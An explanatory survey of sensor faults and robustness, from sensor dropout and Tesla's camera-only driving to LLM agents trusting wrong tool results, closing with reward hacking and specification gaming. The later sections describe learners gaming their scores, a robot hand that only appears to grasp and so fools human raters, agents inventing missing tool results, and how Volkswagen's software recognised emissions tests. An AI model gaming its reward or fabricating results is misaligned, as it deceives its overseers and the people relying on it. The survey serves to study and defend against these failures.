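Sensor dropout prepares a network for missing data by blanking out randomly chosen sensors during training, so that the network must give the right answer from the rest. This discourages it from relying on one sensor for everything. The drawback is that relying heavily on the best sensor may be the right thing to do when every sensor works.

Brandt and colleagues measured this cost in their benchmark of programs that estimate one quantity from other measurements, such as heart rate from wrist sensors. The benchmark covers nine datasets, from air quality to motor racing, and corrupts one input channel at a time. They retrained an ordinary network in three ways: using dropout, training it on data with small changes chosen to increase its error the most, and training it to reconstruct faulty channels before it learned the main task. The table, calculated from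 their averages, sets the ordinary network's error on clean data to 1.

| Training | Error on clean data | Error with one faulty channel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| Sensor dropout | 1.27 | 1.88 |
| Most damaging changes | 1.33 | 1.66 |
| Reconstructing faulty channels | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Sensor dropout, with a detector that flags the fault | 1.27 | 1.31 |

On its own, dropout training made the network worse even when a channel was faulty. It had taught the network to manage when a sensor was blank, but a drifting or stuck sensor still produces readings, and the network kept using these false readings. In the last row, something other than the network detects the fault and replaces the channel with its average from the training data. The dropout-trained network then lost only about 3% of its accuracy.

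A designer with a reliable detector could keep both networks and use the ordinary one until the detector flags a fault. That would avoid the 27% penalty in normal operation, although a false alarm or missed detection would result in the wrong network being used.

The benchmark also suggests that accuracy on clean data is a bad way to choose a robust model. ModernTCN, the network with the best results on clean data, had its error more than double on average when a channel was faulty. The error of XGBoost, an older method that combines many decision trees, rose by 28%. The rankings changed from one dataset to another, so these results may not hold for cars.

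### Using surprise to reject a sensor

A network can detect faulty sensors if it learns to predict its own inputs. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next from the recent past and the machine's own actions. The method resembles the classical residual test, except that the model comes from training data instead of equations.

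Let *h* be the model's summary of the past, *x* the new sensor data and *z* a compact description of the present situation. The model calculates one probability distribution for *z* before using the new data, *p*(*z* | *h*), and another afterwards, *q*(*z* | *h*, *x*). The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

surprise = Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*).

For example, suppose *z* is either "lane clear" or "lane blocked", and the model gives "clear" a probability of 90%. If new data lowers this to 85%, the surprise is about 0.01. If the data lowers it to 10%, the surprise is about 1.76.

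When the surprise is abnormally high, the method looks for the combination of sensors that gives the lowest surprise and uses only those to choose the next action. Seven inputs have 127 combinations, so a faster version ranks the inputs instead of trying them all. In the tests, it usually did about as well as the full search. The model also needs dropout training, because otherwise blanking an input would itself raise the surprise.

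Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this in the driving simulator CARLA on three tasks involving a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road. They corrupted up to five of the seven inputs with noise, glare, brightness jitter or delay and didn't tell the software which. The unprotected driver's scores often fell to around zero or below as the failures accumulated. With surprise-based rejection, scores fell only mildly in most conditions, and on random noise the method roughly matched a driver trained on such noise. Its advantage was clearest with glare and jitter, which misled the other drivers badly. Delay lowered every driver's scores somewhat, though they stayed positive with surprise-based rejection. A delayed image still shows the recent past accurately, so it probably stands out less than a white screen does.

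The results are encouraging, but the simulated car had advantages that a real one wouldn't. Four of its seven inputs were overhead maps drawn by the simulator, some of which showed the surrounding vehicles or traffic signals. At least one input was also always clean, whereas thick fog can degrade a real car's cameras and lidar together.

Choosing the least surprising combination of sensors can also mean rejecting a sensor that is working correctly, because the rule favors whatever best fits what the model already predicted, and real events can be surprising too. If a child runs out between parked cars and only the camera can see her, leaving out the camera may give the lowest surprise. HAKUTO-R's software made a similar mistake when it rejected a correct height because the ground had suddenly dropped away. The CARLA tests injected faults into the sensors, so they don't show how often the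 method would reject a correct but surprising reading. The method lets a designer limit this risk by marking some sensors as required, but then it can't reject those sensors when they fail.

A second version of the method handles a machine with one sensor. It rejects a picture if the model's reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal, and uses the model's predictions instead. Those predictions drift over time. In the tests, corrupting more of the pictures generally did more harm than corrupting each one more severely. The researchers suggest that a car in this state could do something cautious, such as pull over.

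### Are cameras enough?

Tesla avoids conflicts between different kinds of sensor by relying on cameras alone, a change it began in 2021 by dropping radar from its cars. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes chief executive Elon Musk's explanation that "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). Musk also argued that cameras and neural networks should be able to drive because people drive with eyes and brains. In 2025 he added that disagreement between the cameras and radar or lidar makes driving more dangerous because it is unclear which to trust.

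A poor second sensor can make an estimate worse. Suppose a camera measures the distance to a car with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and a radar with one of 6 metres because it sometimes picks up reflections from nearby objects. A plain average of the two has a standard deviation of about 3.2 metres, which is worse than the camera alone. If the software instead weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, the standard deviation is about 1.9 metres, slightly better than the camera. The radar therefore does harm only if the software gives it too much weight. The right weights are easy to get wrong in practice because they change with the weather and the surroundings.

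The argument from ambiguity, that two conflicting sensors don't reveal which one is wrong, is weaker. Removing one sensor doesn't correct the other and takes away the sign that something is wrong. A car that gets conflicting readings can slow down while it gathers more evidence, but a car with only one camera may get no such warning when that camera is dazzled. Adding more cameras helps with a dirty lens but much less with fog, which affects them all.

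Different kinds of sensor share fewer of these causes. Low visibility generally has little effect on radar, but fog shortens lidar's range, so Jalopnik's claim that neither is much affected is only right about radar. In the most direct comparison, *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) applied 27 kinds of corruption to camera and lidar data and tested 24 detection models. Models that combined the two sensors were more robust, and camera-only models were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images. Those models are several years old and didn't include Tesla's, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

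Extra sensors can also cause extra false alarms, such as braking for a bridge. How much this matters depends on how dangerous false braking is. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its investigation into the braking in July 2026 because it had found little demonstrated hazard to drivers. The closure doesn't show whether radar makes false braking more common, but it weakens the case for accepting many missed detections to avoid false braking.

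On balance, the evidence favours having at least one sensor that fails differently from the others, provided that the software weights it properly. Musk's comparison with human drivers omits that people who can't see the road usually know it and slow down, so a camera-only car needs a way to detect when its cameras can't see.

### Tesla's degradation detector

When Tesla dropped radar, it built a system to detect when glare, fog or airborne dust has degraded the cameras' view and to alert the driver early enough to respond. The system works alongside Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver remains responsible.

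NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. When it closed this first stage in March 2026, it had identified nine such crashes, which killed one person and injured another. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed more crashes of the same kind, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

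The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it in June 2024 and started work on an update to the detector the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, though it would not necessarily have prevented them, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver reacts in time. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, so the agency believes there may be more.

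In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and will examine six more recent incidents. The nine crashes show that the detector can fail in ordinary conditions. Estimating how often it fails would also require knowing how far the cars drove with FSD in fog or glare.

In its next letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), NHTSA asks for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, as well as the detector's training data, thresholds, and counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses. These requests suggest that the detector is itself a learned system, so it may have the same weakness as the network it monitors. For example, it may also fail to recognise dust at sunset if its training set contained few examples of it.

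NHTSA also asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. In another request, it asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many false alarms, but a silent yellow message is easier to miss, and NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised they needed to intervene.

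Tesla says it has a better remedy for glare, which it calls direct photon counting. The name suggests that the network uses the camera's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. This could recover detail lost in processing, but not from parts of the image sensor that have already reached their maximum reading, and it wouldn't clear fog. NHTSA has asked for test results and a list of the cars that have it.

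Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, describes the investigation as still under way.

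## Do language-model agents and robot policies question a wrong input?

Developers turn a language model into an agent by letting it call tools, such as a web search, a calculator or a booking system. Each tool's result goes into the text the model processes before its next step. The agent relies on these results as an autopilot relies on sensor readings, but the results rarely come with an error range. Tools usually return an error message when they crash, but a wrong number looks the same as a correct one.

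The software around a language model does little to help it question a wrong input. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) surveyed the programs that run language models and the gateways that route requests to them, and found none that annotates even a failed tool result. Some agent frameworks retry failed calls or add advice, but only after a reported failure. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) argues that a silent failure should be attributed to the whole chain between agent and tool, since the tool itself may be working correctly. For example, a database may find 5,000 matching records while the program that connects it to the agent passes on only the first 100.

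### Wrong answers from tools

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five language models a calculator that silently changed a digit, the size or the sign of the correct answer. The models often copied the wrong answer and did far worse than they had without a calculator. Newer models have replaced all five but have the same weakness.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools. They changed only the part that mattered in a correct tool result and counted how often the false content reached the final answer. They also counted this separately for questions the model had answered correctly without the tool.

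| Tool | Plausible error used | Plausible error used when the model could answer without the tool | Unrelated answer or large numerical error used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% |
| Second language model that summarises documents | 40.1% | 26.8% | – |
| Program that does arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% |

In the arithmetic test, plausible errors changed the size of the number by a factor of up to two, and large errors changed it by a factor of roughly 2 to 100. Half of the false numbers also had the wrong sign. Gemini 3.7 Flash used 0.7% of the numbers with large errors. GPT-5.4 nano used 54.7% of them, although it solved 93.6% of the problems without the tool.

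Yang and colleagues also ran part of the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models used about half of the plausible errors. On questions they could answer without searching, they used 33% to 40%. Today's strongest models are newer than any in the study, so current rates may be lower.

Some trust in a search engine is reasonable, because facts change after a model's training ends. But that reason doesn't apply to settled history, such as which animal first orbited the Earth. All 14 models could correctly name Laika, and several still switched to Albert II after a false search result.

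When two Qwen models used a false arithmetic result, their written reasoning contained a mention of a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and the correct value in 64% to 73%. Yet across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the answers containing false content included a warning to the user. The source of a false result also seems to affect whether models use it. Six models used 40.2% of the false arithmetic results that came from a tool, but only 1.8% when the same results came from the user. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so the source may not explain the whole gap.

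Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents noticed a fault separately from how often they recovered from it. In 1,920 trials, six models carried out tasks such as booking travel, and in most trials one tool call went wrong partway through. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases with an error message and 58.8% of cases with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded, so the 58.8% overstates how well they detected the fault. Versions that reason at length before answering noticed faults less often than their ordinary counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points, and recovered no more often. The six models, which include Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are no longer current. Kraishan could count only what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a conflict without mentioning it counted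 as missing it.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes agents that get an error message from a tool and then invent the missing result, which hides the failure. A second model that checked the agent's work against the tool outputs made this less common. An error message can also be wrong. A payment may go through just before the connection times out, and an agent that tries again without checking will pay twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a small program that reduces this risk by checking whether the action has already happened before allowing a retry.

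### A total ten times too large

Suppose an agent has to report what a small office paid for electricity last year. Each of the 12 monthly bills is between €310 and €480, and the correct total is €4,680. The bills use a decimal comma, as in "390,0", but the import tool drops the comma, so it returns a total of €46,800 with no error message.

| Check | What it shows | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
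| Rough estimate | Twelve bills of at most €480 can't exceed €5,760 | A glance at the bills and one multiplication | A 10% error, which gives €5,148 |
| Second method | Adding the original bills separately gives €4,680 | Another tool call and a second reading of the bills | An error that both methods share |
| Units | €46,800 for 15,600 kWh is €3 per kWh, but the contract says €0.30 | Finding the meter reading and the contract | An error too small to stand out from normal price changes |

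The second method can catch the smallest errors, but only if it is independent. A new program that adds up the same imported figures will also get €46,800, which is a common-cause failure. Similarly, Yang and colleagues assigned one false answer to each question in their search test, so an agent's repeated search could appear to confirm it.

A check also has to test the point in doubt. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that did not assess whether the evidence was physically plausible, then reported that the timestamps were "in full alignment". Similarly, an electricity total of €46,800 would pass a test that only checks whether the number is positive.

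How much checking is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If the tool is wrong once in 1,000 uses and a wrong total costs €500 to correct, a perfect check saves an average of 50 cents per use. That justifies a two-cent tool call, but not five minutes of an accountant's time.

### Getting agents to check without rejecting the truth

Yang and colleagues added different instructions to the prompts of six models.

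| Instruction | Accuracy with correct search results | False search results used | False arithmetic results used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with what you know | 90.9% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicts with more tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% | 30.4% |
| Tell the user about conflicts | 93.3% | 72.0% | 38.6% |

Asking for verification seems the best of these, though most false search results still got through. Kraishan's more general request, to check briefly whether each result was as expected, made no clear difference in the two models tested. Sun and colleagues warned models that the calculator could be wrong, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it also reasoned step by step. Their models only had to judge one calculation at a time, whereas Kraishan's were in the middle of a longer task.

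Labelling false search results as unreliable did little to stop models from using them. When Yang and colleagues gave false results a reliability score of 0.10 out of 1, six models still used 71.5% of them, compared with 73.7% when the score was 0.95. Using the label "Low" instead of a number lowered this slightly further, to 70.3%.

Ordinary software can check results before they reach the model. The rules tested in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) caught 25 of 30 faults that showed up in structured values, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text. They also flagged 0.8% of about 53,000 recorded responses from public tools. If one result in 1,000 were wrong, and the rules caught 83% of wrong results and flagged 0.8% of correct ones, only about 9% of flags would point to a wrong result. The true figure may be higher, since some of the recorded flags were for genuine errors, but an agent that threw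 away every flagged result would still discard many correct ones.

An agent that checks its inputs can reject correct ones, as HAKUTO-R's software did with a correct height above the Moon. An agent that compares results with its training data is especially prone to this mistake because that data goes out of date. If an election has brought in a new chancellor since training, a correct search result will conflict with what the model learned. This may partly explain why the instruction to compare lowered accuracy on correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Sun and colleagues found that their smaller models also rejected many correct calculations when told to expect errors.

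A surprising result is therefore a reason to check another source before deciding. If the office had switched to electric heating, its total might really have doubled, and the winter bills would show the increase.

### When a picture and a text disagree

A vision-language model takes both images and text, which can conflict, as when a caption calls a blue sky grey. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten such models pictures with false descriptions and warned them that the text might be wrong. On everyday photographs, when LLaVA-NeXT-7B's answer matched one of the two sources, it matched the text 86% of the time. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 29%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 78% to 71% and that of the Claude Sonnet model of the time did not fall. Deng and colleagues called the general pattern of favoring text "blind faith in text".

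Newer models have replaced all of those, and the pattern never held for every model. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) showed models a picture with a contradictory caption and asked them what the caption said. Many, including InstructBLIP, reported what the picture showed instead.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation that covers both results. They gradually blurred the images and replaced words in the texts, and measured how the preferences of four small models changed. A simple formula predicted them well:

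*s* = *β*ₜ*e*ₜ + *β*ᵥ*e*ᵥ + *π*.

Here *s* is the logarithm of the odds that the model prefers the text's answer to the image's. The terms *e*ₜ and *e*ᵥ are the evidence from the text and the image, which the researchers measured by showing the model one source at a time. The weights *β*ₜ and *β*ᵥ are fixed for each model and type of task, and *π* is the model's preference before it receives either source.

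Suppose the caption's evidence for "grey" is 4, the photograph's evidence for "blue" is −2, and the model has no prior preference. If the model gives the caption a weight of 0.6 and the photograph a weight of 1, then *s* = 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, so the model prefers "grey" with a probability of 60%. It follows the caption despite giving the photograph more weight, because the caption is more explicit. If blur halves the photograph's evidence, the probability rises to 80%.

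The formula accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth, on combinations of blur and garbled text not used to fit it. On clean inputs, the text's evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image's.

It is sensible for a model to give less weight to a blurred picture, but its final answer may not show that there was a conflict. Two older models tested in *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) usually failed to identify conflicts between text and scene. A developer can look for such conflicts with two extra calls, asking the same question once with only the image and once with only the text, then comparing the answers.

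### Robots with moved, blurred or missing cameras

A vision-language-action model, often called a robot policy, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on simulated tasks after changing one thing at a time, such as the camera's position or the lighting. The table shows three of them, which succeeded on 76.5%, 94.2% and 97.1% of the unchanged tasks. It also includes newer policies from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026).

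| Policy | Camera moved | Noise or blur | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (tested 2025) | 1.1% | 19.3% | 4.4% |
| π0 (tested 2025) | 15.8% | 79.4% | 79.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (tested 2025) | 59.7% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| MCF-Proto (May 2026) | 69.7% | 84.0% | 98.3% |
| w²VLA (June 2026) | 9.8% | 88.1% | – |
| ΔWAM (October 2026) | 60.9% | – | 86.8% |

The policies differ in how they were trained, so small differences between rows mean little. But newer policies clearly cope better with noise and lighting than the first ones did, while a moved camera remains a serious problem. A moved camera still produces sharp pictures, but everything in them is in a slightly different place, much as if the sensor had a bias. The results for w²VLA show that robustness to one fault is a poor predictor of robustness to another.

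A second viewpoint helps a robot policy cope when a camera moves. OpenVLA-OFT uses one camera on the robot's wrist and another watching the scene. When the scene camera moved, the full version succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded on 16.8%. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tests another approach, training the policy on matched pictures of the same moment from different positions.

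A policy can also appear robust because it ignores an input. Rewording the instructions barely reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance, but on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction. When Fei and colleagues replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and policies tended to carry out the original task.

In *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a different fault, the complete loss of a camera. They cut off cameras partway through simulated kitchen tasks that a policy could otherwise complete. They also developed a remedy called MINT, which trains the policy with some views missing and can temporarily replace a lost view with predicted images. The table shows how often the policy GR00T N1.5 still picked up and placed objects successfully when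 the loss occurred 30% of the way through the task.

| Cameras lost | Original policy | With MINT |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 16.3% | 42.3% |
| Both scene cameras | 16.5% | 62.2% |
| All | 0% | 5.3% |

MINT checks its predictions with a kind of residual. When the scene cameras fail, it also predicts the wrist camera's picture and compares it with the real one. If the two differ too much, it stops using the predicted views for the rest of the task. The gains were smaller for a second policy, π0.5, which did slightly worse on these tasks with MINT when the wrist camera was lost early. The test also marks each lost camera as unavailable. A silent failure, such as a camera that keeps sending its last picture, would probably be harder to handle.

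In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of brief camera losses on a real two-armed robot. The robot's policy planned movements in short batches, and the researchers blanked all the cameras for a random 10% of the batches. An ordinary policy succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts with working cameras, but only 2 of 30 with the interruptions. A policy trained by repeatedly blanking whichever input it relied on most succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts both with and without the interruptions. A policy trained by blanking inputs at random succeeded in only 4 of 30, even with working cameras.

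Each of these totals covers five attempts at each of six tasks, so results for single tasks are rough. Still, the more robust policy may have lost some precision. With all its cameras working, it failed all five attempts to close a zipper, while the ordinary policy succeeded three times.

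## Can a controller satisfy its sensors without doing its job?

Suppose the householder replaces the boiler's on-off rule with a program that tries out commands and keeps the one that scores best. The program loses one point for every degree between the thermometer's reading and 20 °C, and half a point for every kilowatt-hour of energy used. Besides the boiler, it can switch on a lamp next to the thermometer. The room starts at 16 °C, and the table shows what each command would do in an hour.

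| Command | Room | Reading | Energy | Score | Score if based on the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 °C | 16 °C | 0 kWh | −4 | −4 |
| Boiler on | 20 °C | 20 °C | 6 kWh | −3 | −3 |
| Lamp on | 16 °C | 20 °C | 0.1 kWh | −0.05 | −4.05 |

The program chooses the lamp, and the room stays cold. The thermometer isn't faulty, because the air around it is at 20 °C. In general, the designer cares about a true state *x*, but the program's score *s*(*m*) is based on a sensor measurement *m*, which depends on *x* and on other things. An action can therefore get the best score by changing *m* when that is easier than changing *x*.

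Researchers call it specification gaming when a controller satisfies its sensors without doing its job, or reward hacking when the controller is a learning program. A specification error ordinarily does harm when an unforeseen situation arises by chance, but a program that searches for high scores tends to find that situation and stay in it.

Without the lamp, the score would rank the other two commands correctly, so whether a score is safe depends on what the program can do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which a score is hackable if switching from one policy (a way of behaving) to another can raise the score while lowering the true objective. Switching from the boiler to the lamp raises the score by 2.95 and lowers the true value by 1.05.

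Skalse and colleagues also proved a theorem that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains. If a program can vary its policy continuously, a score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does or rates them all the same. But the definition of "hackable" is strict, because a score meets it by reversing the order of just one pair of policies, however small the loss.

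### Volkswagen's emissions software

In the best-known real case, people designed the controller to satisfy the sensors without doing its job. US regulators certified cars by measuring their exhaust in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. One schedule, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km. A fixed, public schedule makes results comparable but also lets software recognise the test.

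Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed Volkswagen's method from the engine computer's software and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online:

1. When the engine starts, the software selects test mode if the temperatures and air pressure are within wide limits, which most ordinary starts also meet.
2. It records the time and the distance travelled, and compares them with stored pairs of curves. Each pair marks the shortest and longest distance that a car could have covered at each moment of a known test.
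3. Once the car has strayed outside every pair at least once, the software switches to driving mode. A car on a motorway at 120 km/h, for example, covers 20 km in ten minutes, more than the whole of FTP-75.
4. Some software from December 2014 also ruled out certain tests if the steering wheel stayed more than 20° off centre for a second. A car on rollers has no corners to take.

The software started in test mode because the car could fail the test if the software mistook it for normal driving. The opposite mistake only made the car run cleaner than Volkswagen wanted.

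In driving mode, the software could change the fuel injection and how much exhaust the engine recirculated. Recirculation reduces nitrogen oxides, which are harmful pollutants, but produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. According to New York's legal complaint, which Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use instead of the required 120,000.

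Unlike the lamp, this software didn't falsify the measurement. The car was clean during the test, and the laboratory's instruments measured its emissions correctly. Regulators wrongly assumed that the car would behave the same way on the road.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues checked that assumption by driving three diesel cars with a portable analyser attached to the exhaust (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). Their report didn't name the cars, but *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) identifies two of them as Volkswagens.

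| Nitrogen oxides | First Volkswagen | Second Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | 0.043 g/km | 0.043 g/km |
| In the laboratory | 0.022 g/km | 0.016 g/km |
| On the test routes | 15 to 35 times the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |

The first car therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Ordinary explanations don't account for this. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions. When the team tested one car with the portable analyser and the laboratory's equipment together, the analyser measured 0.015 g/km and the laboratory's equipment 0.018 g/km, a difference too small to explain a factor of five.

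The study raised questions that led US and Californian regulators to the software, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. The cars' emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

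Volkswagen has admitted that this was deliberate. In a statement of facts agreed with the US Justice Department, it accepts that engine development supervisors realised they couldn't build a diesel that both met the new US limits and attracted enough buyers. They and other employees knew the software cheated the test, and they hid this from regulators. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that the supplier, Bosch, had created the function and Volkswagen had enabled it. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty (Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*). The road study that exposed the gap had a budget of about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

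Other manufacturers used simpler signals. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors made some Cadillacs run a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which stopped the engine from stalling but raised carbon monoxide above the limit. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off. In the Fiat 500X, Contag and colleagues found a timer that made the car clean out its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as a standard test.

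### Tricks that nobody designed

An automatic search can produce similar results without anyone planning them. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, generates many random designs, scores them, and makes altered copies of the best for the next round.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, at 25 kHz. They deliberately left out capacitors, which such a circuit normally needs to keep time. Their score rewarded a strong output, the right frequency and a steady rhythm over a sample of 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. Evolution had produced a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers, which happened to be steady for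 long enough to score well.

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a reprogrammable chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The circuit worked without a clock, but it needed some cells that had no obvious connection to the output, and the same design worked less well on another part of the chip. The design depended on physical quirks of the small piece of silicon it had evolved on. This is a milder case than the radio, because the circuit did the job it was scored on. Its score was misleading only about how well the design would work elsewhere.

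The 2017 grasping experiment used human judgement as the sensor. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the hand looked closer to grasping an object, and the program learned its reward from those choices. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators couldn't judge depth from their single viewpoint. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

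Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented first-hand accounts. They selected surprising cases, so the collection shows that such results occur in many kinds of system but not how often.

### Why a learner can't find the error alone

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that, without further assumptions, even a better learner cannot recognise a false score and ignore it. In their example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

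Suppose the robot's sensor reads 1.0 in the shower and 0.6 while the robot cleans the kitchen. The readings may be right, or the sensor may report one minus the true value.

| Activity | Reading | True value if the sensor is right | True value if the sensor is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Cleaning the kitchen | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The robot receives the same readings in both cases. Spending all 100 steps in the shower would earn it 100 points in one case and 0 in the other, while spending them in the kitchen would earn it 60 and 40, respectively. Either choice could leave it 40 points short of the best result. Dividing its time equally would leave it 20 points short in both cases, which is the smallest shortfall it can guarantee.

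The proof works the same way for any number of states. Every set of true rewards has an opposite set that could have produced the same readings, and a policy loses under one set whatever it gains under the other. When no kind of corruption can be ruled out, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy.

The theorem allows for sensors that are reversed everywhere, which a designer can usually rule out. Everitt and colleagues found that even limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough to prevent failure. In environments they constructed, at most two states give false readings, yet a learner that treats readings only as evidence about the true reward can settle permanently on one of those states. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can lose an average of 0.99 points per step out of a possible 1. This happens because the learner can check a state's reward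 only while it is in that state, so nothing ever contradicts the shower's reading.

### What independent evidence changes

A learner can do much better if it can find out about a state from somewhere else. Suppose there are two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the readings a robot takes inside it.

| What the robot can observe | Readings | Possible true values |
|---|---|---|
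| Each room only from inside | First room 0, second room 1 | (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| Both rooms from each room | (0, 1) from both | (0, 1) only |

With observations from both rooms, any other answer would mean that both were corrupt. In general, if at most *q* states corrupt their readings, a majority vote among more than 2*q* observing states reveals a state's true reward, as with redundant sensors. A common cause can defeat this vote too. A single observation from a state known to be safe also reveals the true reward.

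Everitt and colleagues suggest that the extra evidence could come from watching a person act, from stories that convey human values, or from careful human evaluation of selected situations. Each source has its own errors. For example, a person may act irrationally, and the robot may misread what they want.

Three thermometers in different parts of the house would expose the lamp, because two would still read 16 °C. The portable analyser gave regulators evidence of how the cars behaved on the road, outside the conditions that the software recognised.

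### Robots and simulators in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments mostly study this problem in simulation, where researchers can compare the score with the true state exactly. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives a simulated robot a sensor fault modelled on real legged robots, where hard impacts can disturb the inertial sensors. The simulation adds a false bonus of ten times the contact force whenever the robot moves fast enough and hits the ground hard enough. A standard learner that received the bonus performed worse on the true measure than one that didn't. The researchers suspect that chasing hard impacts kept it from learning to move stably. A false reward can therefore harm a controller's performance even if the controller never learns to collect it reliably.

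*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes in 15 simulated environments, including games and robot control. Its countermeasures reduced the frequency of reward hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests. The paper found the trade-offs harder in practice, partly because of false alarms and learners adapting to the countermeasures.

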